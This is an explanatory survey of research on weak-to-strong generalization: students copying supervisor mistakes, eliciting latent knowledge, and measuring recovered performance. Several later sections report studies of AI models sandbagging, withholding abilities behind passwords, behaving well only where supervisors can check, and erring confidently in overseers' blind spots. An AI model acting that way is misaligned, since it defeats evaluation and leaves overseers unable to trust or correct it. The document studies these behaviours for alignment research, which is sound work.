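*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives the example of identifying a car's make from a photograph. The supervisor relies on the car's overall design, which is complicated, and the student relies on its logo, which is simple. The mistakes the supervisor makes because it learned from few examples depend on the design and are almost unrelated to the logo, so they act like random noise in the student's training labels. The error they cause in the student shrinks in proportion to $d/N$, where $d$ is roughly the number of features the student needs and $N$ is the number of weak labels, so doubling the number of labels halves this error.

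In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), some examples contain an easy signal, some a hard one and some both. For the student to generalize well, a large enough share must contain both, presumably because the supervisor can label those correctly from the easy signal while the student learns the hard one. When data are scarce, the student can fit the supervisor's labels completely and still generalize well, though this overfitting is harmful under other conditions. When data are abundant, early stopping is crucial.

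The difference seems to come from whether the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes. More data averages out mistakes that look random to the student, but if the mistakes follow a pattern the student can represent, more data teaches it that pattern. This happened on OpenAI's preference data when the gap between supervisor and student was wide. Collecting more human labels therefore may not help.

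### When models make the same mistakes

If the student's gain comes from not sharing some of its supervisor's mistakes, the gain should be smaller when the two models already tend to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this pattern in their replication and measured its strength.

The similarity measure had to exclude agreement that comes from accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they match on 68% by chance. If they actually match on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also takes into account the models' probabilities and, on multiple-choice questions, whether they chose the same wrong answer.

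Across Goel and colleagues' 12 pairs of models, the similarity between the supervisor and the untrained student correlated at −0.85 with the student's gain. Much of this correlation arises because more similar models also tend to be closer in accuracy. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, which makes similarity a modest predictor that accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. They also say they have not shown that similarity causes smaller gains, because nobody yet has a good way to make one model less similar to another without making it worse.

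They then compared 130 public models on two sets of difficult questions. They matched each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so shared training methods within one company could not explain the result. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

This is a problem for plans in which AI systems supervise one another, because the supervisor will tend to miss what the student misses. It doesn't contradict the finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, since that finding is about small supervisors and much larger students, while this comparison is between models of about equal ability.

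Neither result directly measures similarity between models and people, but Goel and colleagues cite earlier work on image recognition in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like those of humans. If the same is true of language models, human supervisors will have less to teach them.

### People as the weak supervisors

The obvious test is to put people in the supervisor's place. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- and nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models of the day to check whether the results would be similar. One of the few studies to try anything like this, by Ye and colleagues, used people working under time limits, but it compared ways of using human judgements and did not separately test whether the student copied human mistakes.

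*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used a task at which language models are much better than people. The task is to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five annotators got 60% of the test pairs right. A model got 80% right when its prompt contained correctly labelled examples, and fewer when the examples had human labels instead.

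This is weak evidence that the model copied human mistakes, though it looks like human supervision holding back a superhuman ability. Only 53.8% of the human labels in the prompt were right, which is hardly better than guessing. A model can learn little from 48 labels of that quality, whatever pattern the mistakes follow.

In a second comparison, Wen and colleagues used Alpaca, a dataset in which people choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on crowdsourced labels, one per pair, and it did substantially worse than the same model fine-tuned on labels it had generated itself. They scored both models against the majority view of four people. Random mistakes by individual annotators should partly average out in training, so the crowd labels may have contained errors that the model could learn, though nobody has checked this.

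The method for generating the labels might avoid imitation altogether, because no person supplies a label and so the model has no human labelling mistakes to fit. The program starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly picks an example to label or relabel. It chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given all the others, and resolves contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both being marked true. It keeps a change if the whole set becomes more predictable and consistent. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes also keeps a change that makes the set worse.

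The method does not rule out a human simulator, which reports what people would say instead of what is true, because either kind of label could be equally predictable and consistent. There is some evidence that the 70-billion-parameter model did not become one. Its own labels were as useful as correct ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a model that repeated popular beliefs should have done badly. But people have also written extensively about why those beliefs are wrong, so this test is easier than one about mistakes that nobody has noticed.

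The method also can't find out what people want when their preferences are unusual. Wen and colleagues created a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. Some human supervision is therefore needed to specify the task, even if relying on it for answers is harmful.

They also tried the method on a commercial model. They trained one reward model on self-generated labels and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, then used each to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A further reward model scored the two assistants about equally on average, rating the one trained without human labels higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Similar scores from one reward model don't establish that the assistants were equally good.

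An optimist can conclude that developers can reduce copying. They could use raters with different backgrounds so that fewer mistakes form a pattern, leave out information that identifies the rater, and let people skip questions they can't judge. Self-generated labels could then cover the skipped questions.

These measures work best against mistakes that vary from person to person. If everyone misjudges the same subtle security flaw as safe, adding raters only makes the wrong label more consistent. The pessimist therefore has a strong case about naive training when people share the same mistakes and a model can predict them. No one knows how often both conditions will hold. None of these studies trained a strong model on a mistake that most people make and then measured how often the model repeated it.

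## Whether the student already knew the answers

The student in the 2023 experiment may have improved on its supervisor's labels because it had already seen better answers during pretraining. Many of the tasks probably occur in pretraining text in some form, for instance as questions and answers on online forums. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models had seen simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the 22 language datasets. If so, the weak labels may only have indicated which familiar task the student should do.

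No such text would exist for abilities that no person has, because nobody could have written the answers. A superhuman model might acquire these abilities through reinforcement learning, or from patterns in its data that people have never described. Burns and colleagues expect such *latent* abilities to be harder to elicit than ones that appear directly in the training text. They call this difference between their experiments and the superhuman case "pretraining leakage".

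### How much the labels have to convey

A student needs very little supervision to pick out a task it already knows. Suppose it has 1,000 candidate rules for answering some yes-or-no questions. One rule is right, and the others are unrelated to the correct answers. A supervisor labels 2,000 questions with 60% accuracy, and its mistakes are random. The right rule will match about 1,200 of the labels. The others will match about 1,000 each, and the best of them perhaps 1,070. The labels clearly single out the right rule even though 800 of them are wrong, and a student that adopts that rule will answer every question correctly.

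This works only because the right rule is already among the student's thousand candidates. Otherwise, the student would have to build the rule from labels that are wrong 40% of the time. Leakage matters because human-written answers may have put the right rule among those candidates.

### What prompting brought out

Prompting the student without fine-tuning it is one way to test what it already knew. Burns and colleagues took seven of the language tasks, covering science, reading comprehension, social situations and ethics, and compared fine-tuning on correct labels with two kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt only described the task, while a five-shot prompt also gave five examples with correct labels. Both kinds of prompt did poorly for most model sizes but much better for the larger models. With the largest, five-shot prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

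The researchers then put weak labels in the five-shot prompts. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels and rose with the quality of the supervisor, so the labels still mattered. Small students did worse with these prompts than with naive fine-tuning on weak labels, but the largest students did at least as well, even though a supervisor with 60% accuracy would get two of the five labels wrong on average. Students can hardly have learned the tasks from so few labels of that quality. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally still did better than either method.

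Soon after publication, one reader inferred from these results that leakage explained much of the effect. If a five-shot prompt already achieves most of the PGR, the student doesn't need fine-tuning, and the weak supervisor is only eliciting knowledge the student already has. The natural reply is that elicitation is the stated aim, so by the researchers' standard it is good news that the student already knew the answers.

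The reply is correct, but it doesn't resolve the worry about leakage, which is that the student knew the answers because people had written them down. Prompting can't show whether it would have known them otherwise.

Prompting may also make elicitation look easier than it is. A base model continues text plausibly, so prompts should work best on tasks that people often do in writing. Fine-tuning rewards a correct output however the model arrives at it. Burns and colleagues therefore conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, which is one reason they focused on fine-tuning. If they are right, the near tie between the two methods for the largest models would not hold for latent abilities. They left testing the conjecture to future work.

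### Students that had never seen an answer

There was no leakage of this kind in the side experiment where AlexNet supervised classifiers built on two DINO models, because the DINO models had learned from photographs without category labels. They could not have remembered the labels or been prompted for them. The researchers kept both models fixed and trained a linear classifier on each model's internal activations. The training labels were AlexNet's guesses for 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of categorized images.

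On another 10,000 photographs, the two students beat AlexNet by 4.1 and 7.6 points. Burns and colleagues present this as a proof of concept that weak supervision can elicit latent abilities. It also refutes the most sweeping version of the leakage objection by showing that students can beat their supervisor without having seen anyone do the task.

The result is less reassuring about abilities beyond human level. People chose the categories and can sort these photographs themselves. Training like DINO's also tends to group photographs that show similar objects, so the categories were probably close to groupings the students already had. It's unclear whether a superhuman model would already have a grouping that matches "code that is safe to run" as closely.

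The student probably had difficulty imitating its supervisor's mistakes in this experiment too. AlexNet and the DINO models process images very differently, and a linear classifier on fixed activations may not have been able to reproduce many of AlexNet's mistakes. The experiment therefore tested a student that had not been shown the answers in pretraining, but probably not one that could easily imitate its supervisor's mistakes. Both conditions could hold for a superhuman model supervised by people.

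For language, the nearest equivalent is the blog-post task from Wen and colleagues, in which people identified the male author 60% of the time and a well-prompted model 80%. The model is unlikely to have become so much better than people by copying their guesses. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later got about 75% on this task with no examples in the prompt, and about 78% with many correctly labelled examples (*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*). Most of this better-than-human ability could therefore be elicited without examples, which counts against the expectation that latent abilities are hard to elicit.

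This is only one task, though, and a favourable one. Pretraining is designed to pick up patterns in text, including differences in how men and women write. The posts also come from a widely used academic dataset that includes the writers' self-reported gender, and Llama's pretraining data may have contained that dataset.

None of these experiments used a stricter test, in which the language model has an ability that its supervisors lack and that it learned without human examples, perhaps by reinforcement learning.

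### Reading the answers from the student's activations

Burns and colleagues also looked for correct answers in the student's activations. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, while leaving the model unchanged. If the probe is accurate, the model represents the concept in a form that is easy to extract. The researchers treat the probe's accuracy as one possible measure of how *salient* the concept is to the model.

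On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers trained linear probes with correct labels, which reached an average accuracy of 72%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%, so the activations did not represent the concepts in a fully linear way. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a new linear probe on it with correct labels. This probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap, so fine-tuning on labels that were often wrong had made the right answers easier for a linear probe to extract.

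The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. This supports the optimistic reading, because the student's activations contained better information than its answers did. Burns and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on weak labels and then using a probe to elicit the concept. However, they trained their own probe on correct labels, so its 78% accuracy shows that the information was in the activations, but a developer without such labels might not be able to extract it. Because a probe is simple, a small number of expert labels might be enough to train it, but the experiment doesn't show how many it would need.

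The result suggests that weak training strengthens a concept as well as selecting it. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove something similar for reward models built from two-layer neural networks. In their setting, training on a weak specialist's outputs teaches the strong model the direction in its activations that the task requires, without losing its other abilities. Their strong model starts with pretrained knowledge already organized into separate subspaces, so the proof doesn't show whether a real model would have superhuman knowledge organized this way.

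### Correct labels for easy questions only

Developers may be able to avoid wrong labels by relying on easy-to-hard generalization, which means training a model only on questions that people can answer correctly and hoping that it applies what it learns to harder ones. The source of the student's knowledge is then especially important, because the labels contain no information about the hard cases.

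Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how well human players do on them. They trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles, varying the maximum rating from 800 to 1300. Even with the lowest maximum, the trained models did better than zero-shot prompting on the full range of puzzles. The benefit often generalized to puzzles rated 1500 or more, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, the models did about as well as with zero-shot prompting or slightly worse.

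For language tasks, the researchers defined a question's difficulty by the size of model needed to answer it consistently. They kept the number of training examples fixed and used only correct labels, so only difficulty varied. Accuracy generally rose when they allowed harder examples into the training set, although large models trained on easy examples often did well. In a preliminary test, they had GPT-4 judge which questions were easier, and training on the easiest 30% or 50% gave very good results on hard questions. GPT-4's judgements were noisy, so some of the "easy" examples may have been hard.

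Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They measured difficulty in seven ways, six of them based on human judgements such as school grade level. Models trained on easy questions often generalized well to hard ones, and sometimes did as well as models trained on hard questions. Hase and colleagues add that even a developer who cares mostly about hard questions can be better off collecting easy data, because hard data cost more and contain more mistakes.

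Leakage may explain why these results look better than the chess results. A question from a higher school grade often asks for a less familiar fact, but the task is the same kind. If the model has already read the fact, easy questions are enough to teach it the task. A hard chess puzzle may require a longer calculation, and practice on easy puzzles may even teach a model to play the obvious move. On this reading, easy-to-hard generalization works well when the student already has the harder knowledge and much less well when it has to work out the answer. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

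### Elicitation without labels

If the student already has the right concept, it may not need a supervisor at all. The method that Wen and colleagues developed, which Anthropic's 2026 study with automated researchers used as a baseline, relies on labels that the model generates itself. The researchers compared these labels with correct or human ones, and with labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant that had trained extensively on human feedback. The accuracies of the resulting Llama models, in per cent, were:

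| Task | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Helpful and harmless replies (Alpaca) | 65.5 (crowdsourced) | 65.2 | 68.0 |

The Llama models did better with their own labels than with GPT-4o's on all four tasks. Wen and colleagues also added random errors to correct labels until those labels were only as accurate as the model's own. The model's own labels still worked better in prompts, and they suspect this is because those labels fit the model's understanding of the task. Labels used in this way seem mainly to identify a concept the model already has.

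This method also has limits. A Llama model with eight billion parameters did moderately worse on TruthfulQA with its own labels than with correct ones. On Alpaca, the method almost always gave every example the same label unless it also enforced logical consistency. When Wen and colleagues trained reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 production-grade human labels gave better average results than self-generated ones. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models were close to guessing, but the one trained with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Those labels seem to have supplied something that the model could not find by itself. However, a reward model trained with 5,000 self-labelled examples did 6% better than one trained with only 512 human labels.

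Wen and colleagues consider whether the models had seen the test data in pretraining. They could not inspect Llama's pretraining data, but they point out that the model's zero-shot accuracy was close to guessing and that the data for the Claude experiment were certainly not in Claude's pretraining corpus. This is reasonable evidence that the models had not memorized the answers. It is weak evidence against leakage in the broader sense, because Claude had presumably read a great deal about what people find helpful.

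In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava and colleagues investigated why the method works and found that much simpler techniques perform nearly as well. Few-shot prompts with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a percentage point of few-shot prompts with correct labels. On school mathematics, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so these examples must help by showing the model the form of the task.

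The original prompts also ended with a stray space, after which Llama tends to produce a number instead of "True" or "False". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly in the zero-shot setting and more with random labels. Some of the apparent difficulty in eliciting answers therefore came from the prompt's formatting.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The consistency check used information about which answers were correct, because it required all the wrong answers to a question to have the same label. If the model recognized one answer as obviously false, the check could lead it to label the other wrong answers false too. This weakens the evidence that the model had avoided repeating popular misconceptions.

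They also had trouble reproducing the method. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. The original team confirmed the settings were the same. One of its members had earlier replicated the findings with different code and a different model, so the method can work, but it seems fragile. A developer without correct labels would not know when to stop the run.

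The simple label-free techniques matched fine-tuning on correct labels only when the training set was small. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased it from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about ten points, while the label-free techniques improved by less, failed to improve or collapsed. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* attributes the difference to longer training on correct labels, which probably teaches the model something new.

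This supports EleutherAI's suggestion that part of the gap is new learning from correct labels. If the ceiling model trains on more correct labels, the same weakly trained student will have a lower PGR, even though the weak training elicited just as much of its knowledge. OpenAI's chess models trained on 50,000 puzzles, so part of the gap there may be knowledge that no elicitation could have recovered.

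### What a weak supervisor adds

Label-free methods find whatever concept best organizes the data for the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalizes this by defining coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and showing that the most coherent set is also the one the pretrained model can describe most briefly. That set is not necessarily the one people want, which is why Wen and colleagues' method could not discover the preference for poems about the sun.

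*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that elicitation methods often label by the wrong concept even when the model is familiar with the right one. One dataset contains political statements labelled for both truth and political leaning. Every method produced labels that fitted political leaning better than truth when the prompt asked about leaning, and all but one type of method still did so when the prompt asked about truth. Adding a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. Changing the grammatical tense of a solution lowered accuracy by no more than two points for most methods, presumably because tense is less salient to the model.

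Canavan and colleagues included easy-to-hard methods in these tests, using probes trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two things is larger. These probes had much the same trouble with salient features. They did better at detecting malicious computer commands when the unlabelled examples were almost all safe, because they didn't use those examples. With a 70-billion-parameter model, such a probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, and no other method exceeded 75%. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it did so only 67% of the time. Combining easy labels with label-free training helped in only some cases.

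Another of their tests addressed missing knowledge more directly by mixing mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct label. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the value judgements scores near the middle. None of the methods did this reliably, and their confidence was similar for both kinds of statement. These methods may therefore give a confident answer to a safety question even when the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, and nobody would notice without correct labels.

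A weak supervisor can help with the first of these problems. In the earlier example with 2,000 labels, suppose the student is choosing between truth and an unrelated political leaning. If the labels are 60% accurate and their errors are random, truth matches about 1,200 of them and political leaning about 1,000, so even poor labels favour truth. Poor labels could convey the preference for poems about the sun in the same way. But if the supervisor's mistakes follow its politics, political leaning may match the labels better than truth does, and supervision will then make the student more likely to learn the wrong concept. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, so it is unknown how bad the labels can be before this happens.

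A model can learn what people want from this kind of supervision, but it can't gain knowledge that neither it nor the supervisor has. The label-free results are encouraging for elicitation because they show that a model may need very little help on familiar tasks. They also make the 2023 language results less impressive, since a student that needs almost no supervision will look successful under almost any supervisor.

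## Models that hide what they can do

The student models in these experiments may have needed little help to show their abilities, but they had no reason to hide them. Burns and colleagues assume that a superhuman model will also have no reason to hide its abilities when developers first apply weak supervision to it, because they do not expect a pretrained base model to be highly *agentic* (that is, to pursue long-term goals). Their plan is to elicit superhuman abilities from this "capable but safe" model and use them to create an aligned model, which may well be an agent.

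### Why the hopeful reading depends on this

Weak labels can show a base model which task people want it to do, and the model has no stake in the outcome. Training is harder if the model is *sandbagging*, which van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *AI Sandbagging*, define as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. They prompted the models they studied to underperform, so their work is about whether models can sandbag, not whether they tend to.

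A model could also behave well wherever people can check its work and badly elsewhere. If people can label only 800 of 1,000 cases, a model that behaves well on all 1,000 fits the labels no better than one that behaves well on just those 800. The human simulator fails in a similar way, but a model with goals of its own could also adapt when people add new checks.

Withholding could even inflate the PGR. Suppose a supervisor is 60% accurate, its student is 72% accurate, and the same large model is capable of 90%. If the model also underperforms when trained on correct labels, reaching only 75%, the measured PGR will be 0.8. With the true ceiling of 90%, it would be 0.4.

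Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose, from most other misalignment risks, in which it does well by a flawed measure. Training a model to do well therefore works directly against sandbagging, which gives developers an advantage. But weak labels make this training less effective because they sometimes reward the wrong answer.

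### Students with conflicting goals

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tested whether students behave well only where the supervisor has knowledge. A small model taught a larger one to prefer harmless replies, while a second training signal pulled the larger model in another direction. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train both models on correct labels. Count a test case as *known* to a model if its confidence in the correct answer is at least 75%.
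2. Train a fresh copy of the larger model on the small model's labels for harmlessness alone.
3. Train another copy with a conflicting goal added. In the *explicit* version, training rewards the student for leaning further towards a harmful reply whenever it already leans that way. In the *implicit* version, the student also trains on 4,000 comparisons about helpfulness.
4. Find the test cases that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. The *deception score* is the share of these that the larger model knew and the supervisor did not.

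When students from the GPT-2 and OPT families were trained as reward models, all scores were around or above 0.2. Some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor, and scores rose as the gap in capability widened. Yang and colleagues found much the same pattern when students learned only which reply the supervisor preferred, not how confident it was. They found it again with Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

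Yang and colleagues count any positive score as deception, which is a strong word for this result because random mistakes would also produce a positive score. Suppose the conflict turns 100 right answers into wrong ones, and 30 of these are cases that only the larger model could answer correctly, giving a score of 0.3. If such cases also made up 30% of the answers that were right before the conflict, random mistakes would be expected to give the same score.

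The explicit conflict also steers mistakes towards cases that the supervisor does not know. On a training example where a reward-model student leans towards the harmful reply, the weak label and the extra reward combine into a single target, the weak label divided by 1.5. If the supervisor is 90% confident in the harmless reply, the target is 0.6 and the student still learns the right answer. If the supervisor is 60% confident, the target is 0.4 and the student learns the wrong one. The switch happens at 75% confidence, which is also the threshold that separates known cases from unknown ones. A student could therefore get a high score by following this objective, without representing what its supervisor knows.

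This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared with the implicit conflict. But in that setting too, the weak labels are least reliable where the supervisor is unsure, so what the student learned about those cases may have been the easiest to overturn.

Yang and colleagues argue that stronger students are more prone to deceive, because with one supervisor the deception score rose faster than the share of test cases that only the student knew. That can happen even if stronger students are no more prone to deceive. Suppose the supervisor does not know 60% of the cases, and all the new mistakes are spread evenly among them. If a weaker student knows 30% of those cases and a stronger one knows 50%, the share of all cases that only the student knows rises from 18% to 30%, or 12 points. The deception score rises from 0.3 to 0.5, or 20 points, although the mistakes are in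 the same places.

Yang and colleagues also looked for spontaneous deception. They compared students whose training involved no conflict to models trained on correct labels. The scores were lower but again rose with the capability gap. They acknowledge that this comparison can't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes Yang and colleagues' finding as students overfitting to noisy labels, which would make it another case of innocent copying.

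Another of their experiments counts against that explanation. They kept only correct labels on which the supervisor was at least 75% confident, so the student had no mistakes to copy, but the deception scores did not improve. However, the filter also removed every example on which the supervisor was unsure. The student therefore got no harmlessness training on such cases, and the helpfulness data could have had more influence on how it handled them.

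Bootstrapping through an intermediate model consistently lowered the scores, but much of the problem remained. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost. When students learned from preferences alone, those with the weakest supervisors were less accurate than their supervisors.

The experiments are therefore weak evidence that ordinary weak-to-strong training makes a model seek out its supervisor's blind spots, but better evidence that when goals conflict, many of the resulting mistakes occur where the supervisor can't detect them. The implicit conflict is fairly realistic, since developers train assistants to be both helpful and harmless. A developer who used the supervisor to measure the damage would underestimate it, whatever the cause.

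*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites the finding as a reason for caution about its own method, which trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer without a weak label. The classifier may be unreliable if a future model misrepresents what it knows.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built models to withhold an ability. They therefore knew how much there was to recover, whereas Yang and colleagues had to infer what their students knew. Each model did a task well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to restore the ability through further training without the password. Most of the models had about seven billion parameters, and the tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining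 mistakes in code and the multiple-choice test MMLU.

On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU needed a few hundred. The models came close to their performance with the password on every task except explaining mistakes in code. The locked model probably had difficulty imitating the reference explanations there, since training on answers from the unlocked model closed the gap. These results suggest that the strong ceiling would still be a fair measure for a model of this kind, despite the worry about PGR.

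Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models became better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they trained on. The researchers think weak-to-strong generalization probably explains the improvement, because imitating all of the weaker model's mistakes may be too hard for a locked model.

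This is somewhat reassuring for an optimist, because weak supervision recovered part of a withheld ability, much as it recovers part of an ability that a model merely fails to show. Recovering only part of an ability is more worrying when testing whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic had tested Claude 3's knowledge of weapons and hacking by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions from such a test.

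Demonstrations from one area often restored ability in others. Training on one level of difficulty in mathematics worked as well as training on all of them, and some transfer occurred even when the researchers had locked different areas with different passwords. This looks promising for easy-to-hard generalization, although the models were withholding on the easy problems too, so the demonstrations had something to correct. If a model held back only on hard problems, training it on easy ones might change very little, because it would already answer them well. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* sets up a case closer to this, in which a model has instructions to underperform only on olympiad mathematics and a weaker model supplies the training labels.

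### Rewards instead of demonstrations

People who can't write good answers may still be able to recognize them, so Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded the locked model when its own answer was correct. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes if the model's visible answers were good enough to start with. In mathematics, a model that imitated a very weak one rarely produced a correct answer to reward, and training was much less effective. Combining rewards with medium-quality demonstrations often gave good results in fewer steps.

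The rewards in these experiments were always correct, so the successes are less relevant to superalignment. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, a weak judge added little to preference training. It would probably help no more with a model that was hiding its abilities, though Greenblatt and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether built-in withholding is a fair test

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why their success may not carry over to models that withhold of their own accord:

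- A locked model may follow a simple rule about the password, while natural withholding could depend on the situation in much more complicated ways.
- The locked models learned their poor answers from a weaker model that was at least attempting the task. Other models might never show enough of the hidden ability for reinforcement learning to reward it.
- The researchers had trained the models to do the tasks especially well with the password, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to bring back.

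They also checked whether locking models by fine-tuning made them too easy to unlock, since fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially. They trained small models on a toy task with the lock present from the start. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, but further training eventually unlocked them.

The password experiments did not reproduce a model that has a reason to withhold its abilities. The locked models had no goal that better performance would threaten, and they did not try to influence their own training. A model with a reason to hide an ability might keep withholding it during reinforcement learning, which can reward only what the model actually does. But a model that began withholding on its own would not have been trained on thousands of examples of how to do it, so it might withhold less consistently than one that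 had. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

Developers may also not know which models are withholding abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the ordinary ones. The study recommends further training as the remedy for now, which fits the password results. But developers would then have to train models against withholding without first establishing that the models do it, and they would still need good supervision for the tasks that matter.

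### Confident mistakes after reinforcement learning

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) compared students trained by ordinary fine-tuning with students trained by reinforcement learning. On two preference datasets, they measured the share of the student's mistakes in which it gave the correct reply a confidence below 25% while the supervisor was unsure, with a confidence between 25% and 75%. They call this "blind-spot deception", though they gave the student no conflicting goal and nothing to withhold.

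| Dataset | How the supervisor trained | Fine-tuned student | Student trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.6% | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 4.0% | 7.3% |

Reinforcement learning gave the higher figure in all four comparisons. The effect of the supervisor's own training was less consistent. For students trained by reinforcement learning, the supervisor also trained that way gave much worse results than the other supervisor on PKU-SafeRLHF, but better results on HH-RLHF.

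Osooli and colleagues found that these mistakes were most common when the student's confidence varied most from case to case. The rank correlation was 0.93 across the eight settings and 0.89 without the most extreme one. The correlation follows partly from the definition, since a student whose confidence always stays near 50% can't make a mistake that counts. They suggest using the spread of confidence as an early warning, but they have not shown that reducing it prevents the mistakes. Osooli and colleagues tested only Llama models and treat their results as exploratory.

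The results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a student more confidently wrong where its supervisor is poorly equipped to spot the error. Without correct labels, a developer could not easily tell this from a model hiding what it can do. The results give no evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model deliberately deceptive.

### When the model is already an agent

Burns and colleagues can accept most of these results, because their plan applies weak supervision to a base model before it becomes an agent. If the base model has no goals, it doesn't matter how well a later agent could hide its abilities. This answer works well for a system that gets most of its abilities from pretraining. It partly works for one trained heavily by reinforcement learning, since the developer can keep a copy from before that training and use it as a judge.

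The copy will lack whatever reinforcement learning taught the agent. Suppose the base model can be trained to recognize 70% of the security flaws in a large program, and the agent, after extensive practice at programming, could recognize 95%. A judge made from the base model has no motive to lie but will miss many flaws the agent could recognize. Developers could catch more by making the judge from the agent instead, but they could no longer assume that it had no goals.

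This is less serious if reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, because the base model will then contain most of the knowledge a judge needs. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues are consistent with this, but they used only problems the model could already solve occasionally. If long training produces abilities the base model lacks, the original position becomes much harder to defend.

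Burns and colleagues' assumption covers base models "or the equivalent in future paradigms", and they planned to update the experiment if pretrained language models stopped being the dominant approach. But it is unclear what the equivalent would be if a model acquired its superhuman abilities and its goals during the same period of training. There might be no point in training when the model was capable enough to be useful but had no reason yet to hide anything.

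Later researchers have applied weak supervision to models past the base stage, such as the Llama assistants in Le and colleagues' experiments. There is no sign that those models were hiding abilities. But a developer who does the same with a much more capable agent can't rely on the 2023 assumption, and would need separate evidence that the agent isn't hiding abilities.

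## Anthropic's 2026 study with automated researchers

EleutherAI had tried and failed to improve on ordinary weak-to-strong training, so it was unclear whether a better method existed. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a version of the problem to a team of AI agents. The agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap on chat preferences, the kind of task on which the 2023 methods had done worst.

### Two people, then nine agents

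The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an assistant with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with four billion. In their technical post, Wen and colleagues say they chose this pair because the performance gap was substantial, the supervisor did better than chance, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The student was only eight times the size of its supervisor, so we can learn little from the study about much larger differences in size.

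The study used three yes-or-no tasks: picking the better of two chat replies, judging whether a mathematics solution was correct, and judging whether a computer program was correct. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another that differed from it, such as harder programming problems. In the programming data, the researchers balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess whether a program was correct from difficulty alone.

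Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods:

- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on the labels about which the supervisor was confident;
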